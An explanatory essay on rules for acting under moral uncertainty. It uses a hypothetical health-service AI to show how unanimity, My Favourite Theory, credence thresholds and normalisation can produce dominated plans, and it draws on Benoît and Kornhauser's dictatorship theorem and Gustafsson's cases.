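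If no threshold below certainty is safe, we might require certainty. This is the rule of unanimity, under which the AI performs an act only if every theory in which it has some credence permits it. Disagreement between theories then can't produce a plan that they all forbid. Each theory permits every act the AI performs. If its permissions add up, meaning that it also permits the combination of any acts it permits separately, then it permits the whole plan.

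But the health-service AI would be stuck at its first decision, because one theory forbids closing the clinic and the other forbids keeping it open.

Unanimity can also fail when a theory permits each act in a plan but forbids the plan as a whole. Moral uncertainty doesn't cause this failure, because an agent certain of the theory would have the same problem.

A duty to help sometimes is probably the most familiar example. Suppose every theory the AI takes seriously includes a duty to help neighbouring cities now and then, without specifying when. Each week a neighbour asks to borrow a surgical team, and the AI may refuse. After ten years of refusals it has never helped anyone, which every theory forbids, though no single refusal was wrong under any of them.

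A more precise duty would avoid this. If the theories required the AI to help at least once a year, refusing in the last week of a year in which it had not yet helped would be wrong, and unanimity would rule it out as long as the theories' verdicts could depend on the earlier refusals. The failure therefore depends on the duty being vague about how much help is enough, or on the AI not knowing when its last chance to help will come.

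According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman find the same structure in ordinary projects such as writing a good book. No single hour of work determines whether the writer finishes, and the writer would often prefer to do something else. But a writer who always acted on that preference would never finish. On their view, the writer must often enough pass up what seems best at the moment, but needn't follow any particular schedule. This seems right, but "often enough" describes a series of choices, so the requirement can't be applied to one choice at a time.

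In Warren Quinn's 1993 puzzle of the self-torturer, a man prefers to take each step and is not just permitted to. He wears a device that has settings from 0 to 1,000 and passes an electric current through his body. Once a week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently go down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to move up. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, and he would much rather have stayed at 0.

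The self-torturer's preferences are cyclic, like Alex's. A moral theory could have the same defect if it ignored any harm too small for anyone to notice. Suppose a hospital cuts its night staffing by a few seconds each week and spends the savings on something useful. No patient could tell one week's care from the next, so each cut is an improvement according to the theory. But after a thousand cuts the wards are dangerous at night, and the result is unacceptable by the theory's own standards. If all the AI's theories shared this defect, unanimity would require every cut.

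Choices that are each permitted can also together leave someone worse off when a theory can't rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who can take a seven-day beach holiday with her children (A-plus) or a two-month painting course (B). Neither is better for her, but they aren't equally good, because shortening the holiday to six days (A) wouldn't make the course the better choice. Kay is therefore permitted to swap A-plus for B and later swap B for A, which loses her a day at the beach and gains her nothing.

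John Broome finds the same pattern in the story of Abraham. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain, and Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are values that can't be weighed against each other. Abraham is permitted to set out, and at the foot of the mountain he is permitted to turn back. But turning back then is worse than never setting out, because he has already damaged Isaac's trust in him.

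Under unanimity, an AI could make swaps like these only if none of its theories forbade any of them. A single theory that ranked B below A-plus would block the first swap. Giving credence to more theories therefore makes this kind of failure rarer, but also makes it more likely that the AI will have no permissible option.

### Ruling out theories the agent has violated

Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for ties is less restrictive than unanimity, because it bars the agent only from following a theory that the agent has violated more recently than the others in the tie. MacAskill and colleagues explain that when the leading theories permit more than one option, the agent follows the next most credible theory that distinguishes between those options.

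In the mink case, the agent has violated neither theory on Monday morning, so it may follow either. Starting the farm violates the anti-farming theory, so on Tuesday only the pro-farming theory is eligible. That theory forbids throwing the business away, so the minks stay in their cages. For the same reason, an AI that had closed the clinic could not then change the ambulance order.

The rule also stops the three-theory pump. Suppose the AI accepts the first offer and switches from a1 to a3, which violates T1. T1 and T2 both favour the next switch, to a2. T1 is no longer eligible, but T2 is, so the AI may accept. Accepting violates T3. T1 and T3 favour the last switch, to a1 minus, but the AI has now violated both. Only T2 is eligible, and it ranks a2 highest, so the AI refuses the offer and keeps a2, although a1 minus had a two-thirds chance of being better.

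This works for any number of tied theories. At the start, the AI hasn't violated any of them. Each act must be permitted by a leading theory that the AI hasn't yet violated, so at least one leading theory remains unviolated after every act. A theory that is still unviolated at the end of the series has permitted everything the AI did. If its permissions add up, it permits the whole plan, and if it is also a maximising theory, it ranks no available plan higher, so the plan can't be dominated.

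The argument assumes that the theory with the clean record ranks options consistently. If it ranked them in a circle, as Alex does, an AI that followed it would go round the circle too. Gustafsson says that the fault would then lie with that theory and not with My Favourite Theory. That seems fair, though people would still have to live with the results.

It also assumes that the tie lasts. Suppose that just before the final offer in the three-theory case, the AI came across a minor objection to T2 that lowered its credence in T2 slightly below its credence in each of the other two. The AI would then have to follow T1 or T3. Both favour a1 minus, so it would accept the offer and the pump would work.

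Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one theory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival view, so she follows utilitarianism. She then learns that her utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, each with a credence of 30%. The rival view now has her highest credence, although she has learned nothing that supports it.

Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if the agent is certain of never facing a choice on which they differ. But this can split a single view into many theories, each with little credence. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, Tracy has a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She isn't sure how much more, so her 98% is divided among 98 versions with 1% each. Utilitarianism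 is therefore her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when every version of prioritarianism forbids what it recommends.

Gustafsson replies that anyone who objects to this must be relying on one of two ideas. The first is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that is My Favourite Option, which leads to value pumps. The second is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, in which case there is a principled way of grouping theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. The reply shows that counting credences for and against each act isn't a safe alternative. But it doesn't make acting on a theory that is 98% likely to be false any more attractive, and nobody has yet supplied the principled grouping.

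The repaired rule also makes what an agent may do now depend on what it did before. Suppose two AIs run similar health services in similar cities, with the same credences and the same tie between the total-health and worst-off theories. Last year one closed a clinic in its poorest district, and the other kept a similar clinic open. Both are now considering sending ambulances to the poorest district first, which would have the same effects in both cities. The AI that closed its clinic has violated the worst-off theory, so it may not make the change. The AI that kept its clinic open has violated the total-health theory, so it must. They are in much the same position as Huemer's two jurors, and philosophers disagree about whether a rule should take past choices into account in this way.

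Because the rule doesn't let the AI split its choices between two tied theories, how it settles their first disagreement also settles later ones. If that disagreement is over something trivial, such as where to put a bicycle rack, and the AI tosses a coin to decide, the toss also determines what happens to the clinic.

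## A theorem about deciding issues separately

My Favourite Option and credence thresholds can both lead to dominated plans. A theorem about elections shows that, in a large class of rules that treat each choice separately, the only rule that avoids dominated plans is to always follow the same theory. Benoît and Kornhauser proved the theorem for voters who elect several officials at once in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (2009), and published the result the next year as *Only a dictatorship is efficient*.

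In the paper's opening example, three voters choose between candidates A and B for each of three posts: sheriff, judge and fire chief. The table shows whom each voter prefers, with points added to show how much each post matters to that voter.

| | Sheriff | Judge | Fire chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | B (5 points) | A (1 point) | A (1 point) |
| Voter 2 | A (1 point) | B (5 points) | A (1 point) |
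| Voter 3 | A (1 point) | A (1 point) | B (5 points) |
| Winner | A | A | A |

The A candidates win every post by two votes to one. Each voter gets two of the three officials they voted for, worth 1 point each, for a total of 2. All three voters would have preferred the three B candidates, because each voter would then have got the one official they cared about most, for a total of 5.

### The theorem

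Benoît and Kornhauser assume that preferences are separable, which means that a voter's ranking of the candidates for each post stays the same whoever holds the other posts. This excludes a voter who wants a harsh sheriff only if the judge is lenient, and who can't express that on a ballot that treats the posts separately. The preferences in the table are separable; for example, Voter 1 wants B as sheriff whoever becomes judge.

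A seat-by-seat rule fills each seat using only the voters' rankings of the candidates for that seat. If Rᵢ lists all the voters' rankings for seat i, the rule consists of separate functions f₁, …, fₛ and elects the assembly (f₁(R₁), …, fₛ(Rₛ)). The functions can differ from seat to seat and can give some voters more influence than others. The rule is efficient if it never elects an assembly when there is another assembly that every voter prefers.

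The theorem assumes that every seat has at least two candidates. It covers elections with at least three seats, and elections with two seats if at least three candidates compete for one of them. If voters may have any separable preferences, the only efficient seat-by-seat rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter always gets their first choice for every seat.

The loss can be large. In an example from Benoît and Kornhauser, voters fill two seats with three candidates for each, so there are nine possible assemblies. Choosing the candidate with the most votes for each seat produces an assembly that every voter ranks seventh, even though about half the voters rank another assembly second and the rest rank it fourth.

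Without separability, voting issue by issue can easily give bad results. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, imagine five voters deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two of them most want the pool alone, two most want the tennis court alone, and all four think building both would be the worst outcome. The fifth wants both. If each voter votes on each project according to their favourite outcome, both projects pass by three votes to two. But the first four voters had no good way to decide how to vote on either project without knowing whether the other would be built. Benoît and Kornhauser's voters have separable preferences, so they don't face this difficulty, but seat-by-seat voting can still give them a bad outcome.

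### Why the theorem holds

The same rankings of candidates can fit several rankings of whole assemblies. Suppose a voter prefers the A candidate to the B candidate for both sheriff and judge. They rank the pair of A candidates first and the pair of B candidates last, but either mixed pair could come second, depending on which post matters more. A seat-by-seat rule must give the same result whichever mixed pair the voter ranks second.

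The proof is easiest to follow with two candidates, A and B, for each post. The voters stand in a line, in any order, and at first they all prefer A for every post, so an efficient rule must elect A to each. The voters then switch to B for one post, one at a time from the front of the line. Once they have all switched, the rule must elect B to that post, so at some point one voter's switch changes the result. That voter is called the pivot for the post.

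Suppose the pivot for sheriff stands nearer the front than the pivot for judge. Suppose also that everyone up to and including the pivot for sheriff prefers B for both posts, and everyone behind prefers A for both. B then becomes sheriff and A becomes judge, so each group gets the candidate it wants for one post. But the front group may care more about who is judge, and the back group more about who is sheriff. Everyone would then prefer A as sheriff and B as judge. An efficient rule must therefore have the same pivot for every post.

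The pivot must also be a dictator. Suppose that, for some set of rankings for fire chief, the pivot doesn't get their first choice. Let everyone in front of the pivot prefer B for both sheriff and judge, let everyone behind prefer A for both, and let the pivot prefer A as sheriff and B as judge. The pivot gets both of these, while every other voter gets only one of the two officials they want. If the pivot cares most about the fire chief, and each other voter cares most about the post they lost, everyone would prefer to reverse the results for sheriff and judge and give the pivot their favourite fire chief. The original result would then be inefficient, and the only way to rule out such cases is for the pivot to get their first choice every time.

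### From voters to moral theories

MacAskill and colleagues compare moral theories to voters and rules for moral uncertainty to voting systems. We can extend their analogy by treating each seat as a decision and the assembly as a plan. An efficient rule then never leads to a dominated plan, and a dictator is a single theory that the agent follows throughout. Benoît and Kornhauser were writing about elections, so whether their result applies here depends partly on how closely theories resemble voters.

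The same example applies to an AI that gives equal credence to three theories and is considering three proposals. Each theory counts strongly against a different proposal and mildly in favour of the other two. Every proposal therefore has a two-thirds chance of being right, so My Favourite Option requires the AI to accept all three. That plan is worth 2 points on every theory, while rejecting all three is worth 5.

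The theorem applies to My Favourite Option and Borda scores when an AI uses them separately for each decision, because they depend only on the theories' rankings. It also applies to credence thresholds if the theories are maximising, because allowing a rule to approve several options makes no difference, as Benoît and Kornhauser note. Lockhart's range normalisation starts from the sizes of moral differences, but the theorem still applies to it when there are only two options. In that case, it scales every theory's gap between the options to the same size, so it amounts to adding up credences.

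Unequal credences don't help. If the three theories have credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, any two credences still add up to more than half, so the AI accepts all three proposals as before. If one theory has more than half the credence, it settles every decision, which makes it a dictator in the theorem's sense. Other weights won't work either, because the theorem also covers rules that treat voters unequally.

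The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two yes-or-no decisions. In that case, My Favourite Option is safe unless there is a tie. If each of the AI's two choices is more than 50% likely to be right, at least one theory must favour both, so the plan isn't dominated. This guarantee didn't hold for the clinic and the ambulances because each choice was exactly 50% likely to be right.

If each of m choices has a probability above 1 − 1/m of being right, at least one theory must count them all as right. The theories that count a given choice as wrong have less than 1/m of the credence, so those that count any of the m choices as wrong have less than all of it. The probability must exceed two-thirds for three decisions and 95% for twenty. Moral theories seldom agree that much over a long series of decisions.

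### Rules that escape the theorem

The theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, so a rule that uses strengths of preference can avoid its conclusion. If a point is worth the same on all three theories, each proposal has an expected choiceworthiness of (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1. An AI that maximised expected choiceworthiness would reject all three proposals, even if it considered them one at a time. But it would need an exchange rate between the theories.

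The theorem doesn't apply to Gustafsson and Torpman's rule for ties, because under that rule the AI's earlier choices affect which theories it may follow later. If the AI accepted the first two proposals, it would have violated every theory except the third, so it would have to reject the third proposal. The resulting plan isn't dominated, but it is hardly a compromise, since it is worth 7 points on the third theory and 1 on each of the others.

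An AI can also choose among whole plans. This needn't require more information, as Benoît and Kornhauser show with a rule that uses only voters' preferences about individual seats. The rule combines each voter's first choices for the seats into a complete assembly, then elects the assembly that comes up most often. The winner is always some voter's favourite, so the rule is efficient. Benoît and Kornhauser call it an assembly-based rule "in disguise" because it doesn't decide the seats independently.

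The disguised rule is less useful when there are many decisions. Lang and Xia point out that when a small group votes on many issues, every voter may name a different package. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow 1,048,576 plans, so ten theories could easily each rank a different plan first. If the AI weighted these top-ranked plans by credence, it would pick the one from the most credible theory, just as My Favourite Theory does.

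*Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) suggests that this is hard to avoid. The paper considers rules for yes-or-no issues that use only each voter's favourite package. Such a rule is sure to be efficient only if it always picks some voter's favourite. Otherwise every voter may lose on at least one issue, and if each cares most about an issue they lost, they will all prefer the opposite package. An AI that knows only which option each theory favours in each decision therefore can't compromise between theories and also be sure of avoiding dominated plans, even if it chooses among whole plans. To compromise safely, it needs to know which decisions matter most according to each theory.

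Deciding issues separately can also be safe when voters agree about how much each issue matters. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver note that majority voting is efficient if every voter considers all the issues equally important. The majority outcome then has the smallest total number of disagreements with the voters, so no other outcome is better for all of them. Benoît and Kornhauser report a similar result for voters who all rank the seats in the same order of importance and care more about getting their first choice for a seat than about everything that happens on the less important ones. But moral theories often disagree about which decisions matter most, as the total-health and worst-off theories did.

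### Related voting paradoxes

In 1976 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a related paradox, in which most voters are on the losing side of most issues. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three proposals. Three of the voters each favour a different proposal and oppose the other two, while the remaining two voters favour all three. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, but the first three voters each lose on two of the three. If the voters were five equally credible theories, the AI would be 60% sure that most of its decisions were wrong. The plan isn't dominated, however, because two theories favour everything in it.

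In Ostrogorski's paradox, the package that combines the majority's choice on each issue would lose a vote against some other package, which need not be its exact opposite. A dominated plan would lose unanimously to the plan that dominates it.

Conditions that prevent the milder paradoxes don't always prevent dominated plans. According to *The Price of Majority Support* (2022), Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three-quarters. The hundred proposals discussed earlier met this condition, since each had 99% support, but accepting them all was still dominated.

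An AI can face this problem even if it makes its decisions in order and knows what it has already done. Lang and Xia study elections in which voters learn the result on each issue before they vote on the next. This helps when voters' preferences on later issues depend on earlier results. Separable preferences don't depend on them, so the voters vote as they would have without knowing the results, and the theorem still applies. The AI can avoid the problem only if its earlier decisions also affect how its rule treats the theories, as they do in Gustafsson and Torpman's repair.

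### How far theories resemble voters

MacAskill and colleagues point out two differences between theories and voters. The first is that theories have different credences, and they handle this by giving theories unequal votes. The second, which they consider more important, is that some theories provide more information than others. They think Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but that it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. Utilitarianism does provide sizes for such gaps. A rule that uses only rankings may be the best an AI can do with the Kantian theory, but it discards this extra information from utilitarianism.

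The practical case for voting on each seat separately is also weaker when the voters are moral theories. Benoît and Kornhauser accept that simplicity may be a good reason for seat-by-seat elections, since few voters would want to rank thousands of assemblies. But an AI doesn't have to collect ballots, and if a theory's points add up across decisions, the AI can work out the theory's score for any plan from just the points for each option in each decision.

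However, the theorem assumes that voters might have any separable preferences, while an AI may have only a few theories, whose rankings are far from arbitrary. It proves that a rule will fail for some combination of preferences, but a particular AI might never encounter such a combination. Benoît and Kornhauser say that an inefficient result is unlikely in a large election, because among thousands of varied voters almost every assembly will be someone's favourite. An AI with ten theories and a million possible plans can't rely on this.

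A political dictator can ignore everyone else's interests, but moral theories have no interests, so an AI that always follows one theory isn't being unfair to the others. This may be the biggest difference between the political case and the AI's. Defenders of My Favourite Theory could even use the theorem as an argument for their view, since always following one theory is the only kind of seat-by-seat rule that is safe. But always following any other theory would be just as safe, so the theorem gives no reason to follow the most credible one. Safety also requires the AI to follow the same theory in every decision, and an AI that learns from experience and argument may not have the same favourite theory for long.

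## When the AI's confidence in moral theories changes

Following one moral theory keeps an AI out of dominated plans only while that theory remains its favourite. In 2014 Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory partly because it seemed immune to value pumps. By 2022 he had found a case in which My Favourite Theory requires a dominated plan, and he abandoned the theory. The rule for tied theories doesn't help in that case, because the two theories are never tied when the agent has to choose.

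The case, which Gustafsson calls Case Two, has the same gains and losses as the clinic and the ambulances. Suppose the health-service AI has a credence of 0.5 in the total-health theory and 0.5 in the worst-off theory. It knows that a philosopher has just published a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. Once it reads the argument, its credence in the supported theory will rise to 0.6. It will then face one decision, and which one depends on the theory the argument supports.

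| The argument supports | Option | Total-health theory | Worst-off theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total-health theory | Close the clinic (up) | 5 | 1 |
| The total-health theory | Keep the clinic (down) | 4 | 4 |
| The worst-off theory | Change the ambulance order (up) | 1 | 5 |
| The worst-off theory | Leave the ambulances alone (down) | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the AI should go up either way, since the theory it now favours ranks 5 above 4. To calculate this plan's value on each theory, we need the probability of each piece of news if that theory is true. This probability isn't 0.5, because a good argument is more likely to turn up for a true theory than for a false one.

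1. Before reading, the AI thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the argument supports the total-health theory.
2. If it does, the AI's credence in that theory will be 0.6. The probability that the argument supports the total-health theory and the theory is true is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.
3. The AI's initial credence in the total-health theory is 0.5. If the theory is true, the probability that the argument supports it is therefore 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.
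4. If the total-health theory is true, the probability that the argument supports its rival is the remaining 0.4.

If the total-health theory is true, going up at both points has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. If the worst-off theory is true, the same calculation with the theories swapped also gives 3.4. Going down at both points is worth 4 whatever happens.

| Plan | Total-health theory | Worst-off theory |
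|---|---|---|
| Up at both points | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Close the clinic, but leave the ambulances alone | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Keep the clinic, but change the ambulance order | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Down at both points | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory requires the top plan, but the bottom plan dominates it. As in the original pair of decisions, the AI follows each theory on the decision that matters less according to that theory.

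Stronger news would remove the problem. If the news shifts the AI's credence by ε, going up at both points is worth 3 + 4ε on each theory, which reaches 4 when ε is 0.25. So if the AI's credence in its new favourite theory rises to 0.75 or more, it doesn't follow a dominated plan by acting on that theory. The rule fails here when the AI favours one theory, but not by enough to make up for a possible loss three times the size of the gain.

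### Other rules in the same case

Several other rules lead to the same choice. My Favourite Option requires going up because it has a 0.6 chance of being right. Borda scoring and range normalisation both give 0.6 points to going up and 0.4 to going down. Variance normalisation leads to the same choice if the AI applies it only to the options at hand, since with two options it too amounts to adding up credences.

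The AI's original threshold of one half does worse here than before. When the credences were equal, the threshold allowed the dominated plan but didn't require it. Now going up passes with 0.6 and going down fails with 0.4, so the threshold requires that plan.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Sepielli had already pointed out in 2013 that rescaling theories choice by choice can lead to dominated sequences. Avoiding this by comparing the options with a larger set, most obviously all possible options, creates other problems. There are probably infinitely many possible options, so Borda scores would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Range normalisation needs a best possible option, which total utilitarianism doesn't have, since there could always be more happiness.

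Variance normalisation can avoid dominated plans by keeping the exchange rate between moral theories constant. MacAskill and colleagues weight the possible options by a probability measure, which they suggest taking from the agent's most basic prior beliefs. If that measure never changes, it sets the same exchange rate for every choice. Gustafsson objects that what a conscientious agent should do now can't plausibly depend on beliefs it used to have. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the rule leads to a dominated plan.

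Another larger set contains all the plans available at the start. In that set, going down at both points has a Borda score of 2, the two mixed plans score 1.5 each, and going up at both points scores 1. Range normalisation also picks going down at both points. But the AI's decision about the clinic then depends on an ambulance decision it will never face.

### News that doesn't affect the stakes

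In Case Two, the news determines which decision the AI faces. This is odd, because a published argument about ethics wouldn't normally affect whether a clinic comes up for closure. Gustafsson accepts that this link looks unrealistic, and his Case Four removes it.

In Case Four, the AI first learns which theory the new argument supports. It then faces one of two proposals, each equally likely whichever theory the argument supports. One proposal scores 7 on the total-health theory and 1 on the worst-off theory, and the other scores 1 and 7. Rejecting either proposal scores 6 on both theories.

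An AI that follows its favourite theory accepts a proposal when that theory scores it 7 and rejects it otherwise. Suppose the total-health theory is true. With probability 0.6, the news supports that theory and the AI gets 7 or 6, for an average of 6.5. With probability 0.4, the news supports the worst-off theory. The AI then either rejects the proposal it should have accepted and gets 6, or accepts the one it should have rejected and gets 1, for an average of 3.5. The plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3 on the total-health theory and, by symmetry, on the worst-off theory, while rejecting both proposals is worth 6.

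With these numbers the rule fails for any shift smaller than one third, so an AI that acts on its favourite theory could follow a dominated plan even when it is more than 80% confident in that theory. My Favourite Option, Borda scores and both kinds of normalisation also fail if they are applied only to the options at hand. Tarsney's variant of My Favourite Theory, which pools theories that can be compared with one another and follows the most credible pool, fails too if the two theories here belong to different pools.

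### The general argument

Gustafsson thinks that no rule can avoid the problem without comparing theories. His argument has three premises.

1. An agent should not follow a dominated plan, where each theory's expectations are conditional on that theory's being true.
2. What an agent may choose now doesn't depend on options that it can no longer reach. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
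3. Suppose there are two options and two theories that disagree about them, and one theory is slightly more credible. An agent that can't compare the sizes of moral differences across theories must do what the more credible theory says.

When the AI in Case Two decides about the clinic, it can no longer reach the ambulance decision, so by separability it should ignore that decision. It now has only two options and is slightly more confident in one theory, so under the third premise it should close the clinic. By the same reasoning, it should change the ambulance order if that decision comes up instead. Together these choices form a dominated plan, which violates the first premise. Anyone who rules out intertheoretic comparisons must therefore give up one of the three premises.

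#### Dominated plans

A defender of My Favourite Theory could say that the AI never chooses a dominated plan. It reads one argument and then chooses a single act, following the theory it now finds most credible. Why should it care how things looked before it read the argument?

One reason is that the loss is predictable. Suppose a hundred copies of the AI run similar health services in a hundred cities, and each reads a different argument, independent of the others, before making its one decision. About 60 copies will read an argument for the true theory and gain 1 point each. The other 40 or so will read an argument for the false theory and lose 3 points each. Overall, the cities lose about 60 points, whichever theory is true. Anyone who set up all hundred copies should therefore have told them to leave things alone, even though each copy could defend its own decision.

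A smaller worry is that assessing plans seems strange when the agent has nothing to choose. Gustafsson replies that we could add an earlier choice that leads to either this tree or another just like it. The agent would then assess its plans when it faces a real choice, and the problem would remain.

The premise also assumes that each theory has expected values. A theory that only ranks outcomes, as Kant's ethics may do, has no expected value of 3.4 to compare with 4. It could still rank a certain 4 above a gamble between 5 and 1, which would be enough to reject the plan. The argument doesn't apply to a theory that doesn't rank gambles.

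#### Unreachable options

To test separability, suppose a second AI has the same credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and faces the same clinic decision, but was never going to face the ambulance decision. Separability says the two AIs should decide alike. The first AI has no advantage in knowing that its theories disagree about which decision matters more, because the second AI can work this out from what each theory says about ambulances, even if no one ever asks it to change their order.

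The more serious difference is that the first AI could have made a plan before the news arrived and kept to it, which is resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that this would mean ignoring moral evidence, and that no moment is special as the time for making plans. Separability is also less obvious under moral theories on which it matters what an agent could have done earlier. Gustafsson sets this aside by assuming that both theories are consequentialist. This is fair, since a general rule for moral uncertainty should also work for an agent who is sure that some consequentialist theory is true.

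#### Siding with the more credible theory

The third premise looks weaker than the other two, because there are several other things an agent could do.

The rule could treat both options as permissible when the credences are close. The AI would then be free to go down at both points or up at both. The rule would therefore permit a dominated plan without requiring it, which is an improvement but doesn't solve the problem.

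The AI could choose at random, going up 60% of the time. This plan is worth 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.64 on each theory, which is less than 4. Any plan with the same nonzero chance of going up at both points is worse than going down.

The AI could leave things as they are unless every theory favours a change. In Case Two this rule gives the right result, but only by luck. If someone had already scheduled both changes, so that the AI had to intervene to stop them, an AI following the same rule would let them go ahead and end up with 3.4.

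Finally, the AI could follow the total-health theory whatever it reads. It would close the clinic and leave the ambulances alone. That plan is worth 4.6 on one theory and 2.8 on the other, and no other plan dominates it. This rule satisfies the first two premises and needs no comparisons between theories. It is the dictatorship from Benoît and Kornhauser's theorem, and only the third premise excludes it. Under this rule, however, no argument could change what the AI does, however good the argument was.

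None of these is attractive as a general policy, so the third premise holds up fairly well. But it depends on describing the choice in very little detail. With three or more options, a rule could use the relative sizes of the differences in value between options within each theory, without comparing theories. Gustafsson's cases offer only two options at a time, which is why so many different rules agree about them.

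### Which probabilities to use

The figure of 3.4 depends on the 0.6 chance that the argument supports the true theory. Someone might object that the truth of a moral theory doesn't affect what philosophers publish, so the chance of each piece of news should stay at 0.5 whichever theory is true.

There is a formal method that gives this result, called imaging. To image on a theory, we take each possible world in which the theory is false and move its probability to the most similar world in which the theory is true. Gustafsson takes the objection to be that imaging leaves the chances of the news as they were. (The method in the original calculation is conditionalising, which discards the worlds where the theory is false and scales up the rest.)

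Imaging doesn't help My Favourite Theory. With probabilities of one half, going up at both points in Case Two is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 on each theory, which is even further below 4. The objection is to how Gustafsson states the dominance principle, and he replies that the imaging version would rule out too much.

To show this, he uses Case Three and supposes for the sake of argument that scores on the two theories are comparable. The news is now stronger and raises the AI's credence in the supported theory to 0.75. Going up scores 5 on the supported theory and 1 on the other, while going down scores 2 and 6. After the news, going up has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, and going down has 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. An AI that maximises expected choiceworthiness therefore goes up both times.

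| Plan in Case Three | Value on each theory, by conditionalising | Value on each theory, by imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Up at both points | 4 | 3 |
| Down at both points | 3 | 4 |

If the principle used imaging, going up would count as a dominated plan, even though the AI has only responded sensibly to strong evidence. Gustafsson concludes that the principle should use conditional probabilities instead.

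This reply won't persuade anyone who already doubts that agents should maximise expected choiceworthiness. But conditionalising has separate support. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski imagines that an angel gives Heloise a box and tells her, honestly, that opening it will be good. The box contains a creature, either an azzip or a buzzip. Heloise divides her credence equally between a theory on which releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2, and a theory on which these values are swapped. She also thinks the box is equally likely to contain either creature.

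If she keeps the chance of each creature at one half, opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on both theories, so she should leave it shut on either one. That is wrong, because the angel knows what is good. If the first theory is true, the box must contain an azzip, and if the second is true, it must contain a buzzip, so opening it is worth 1 conditional on either theory. If a devil had brought the box and promised something bad, her chances for the two creatures would be the same, but the probabilities conditional on each theory would differ, and opening it would be worth −2 on either theory.

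Podgorski proposes that every rule for moral uncertainty should use them, including My Favourite Theory. This corrects its advice to Heloise, but it doesn't help in Case Two. Once the AI has read the argument, it knows exactly what each option would lead to, so there are no probabilities left to correct, and the AI still goes up.

### Why a fixed exchange rate is enough

Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids dominated plans in these cases at any exchange rate. Let one worst-off point be worth k total-health points. In Case Two, the AI closes the clinic if 0.6 × 1 > 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 0.5. It changes the ambulance order if 0.6 × k > 0.4 × 3, so k must be above 2. No value of k satisfies both conditions.

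| Exchange rate k | Resulting plan | Total-health theory | Worst-off theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Close the clinic, but leave the ambulances alone | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | Down at both points | 4 | 4 |
| Above 2 | Keep the clinic, but change the ambulance order | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Range normalisation fails because its exchange rate, k, changes between decisions. In the clinic decision, it counts 1 total-health point as equal to 3 worst-off points, so k is one third. In the ambulance decision, 3 total-health points equal 1 worst-off point, so k is 3. The AI goes up in both decisions.

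The result holds generally. At a fixed rate, each plan has a single score, which in Case Two is half its total-health value plus half of k times its worst-off value. A plan that is better on both theories must have a higher score. The score is a sum with one part for each piece of news, and the AI's choice after a given piece of news affects only the part for that news. So if the AI chooses the best option after each piece of news, its plan has the highest possible score, and no plan can dominate it.

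This argument doesn't require the rate to be correct. Gustafsson doubts that a non-arbitrary rate exists, but concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness "might still be our best approach", because even an arbitrary rate makes an agent's choices consistent with one another. The only alternative he mentions is that rational agents should be certain of one moral theory, which he admits doesn't help agents who aren't. Others are more hopeful about finding a non-arbitrary rate. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, would set values by asking how much an agent desires an option on the supposition that a theory is true.

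Consistency is a modest benefit. An AI with k fixed at one in a million would never follow a dominated plan, but in practice it would ignore the worst-off theory. Avoiding dominated plans gives us a reason to keep to a fixed rate, but not to choose any particular one.

The guarantee also assumes that the AI uses the same credences for every option in a choice. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose a system that doesn't. Their example is a firefighting robot that can save either a stock of scarce insulin in one room or an unconscious patient in another. The robot has little time to predict long-term consequences, so it gives utilitarianism less weight when it scores an option whose consequences are hard to predict. Its credences can therefore differ between the two options.

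In one version, the robot is unsure between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules.

| | Score for the left room | Weight for the left room | Score for the right room | Weight for the right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

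The robot goes right even though both theories rank the left room higher. The theory with the higher scores gets more weight in the right room, so the robot makes a dominated choice in a single decision, at a fixed exchange rate. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of such systems will sometimes do this. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, as when a university admitted women at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because more women applied to the departments that were hard to get into. They suggest the result isn't necessarily a defect.

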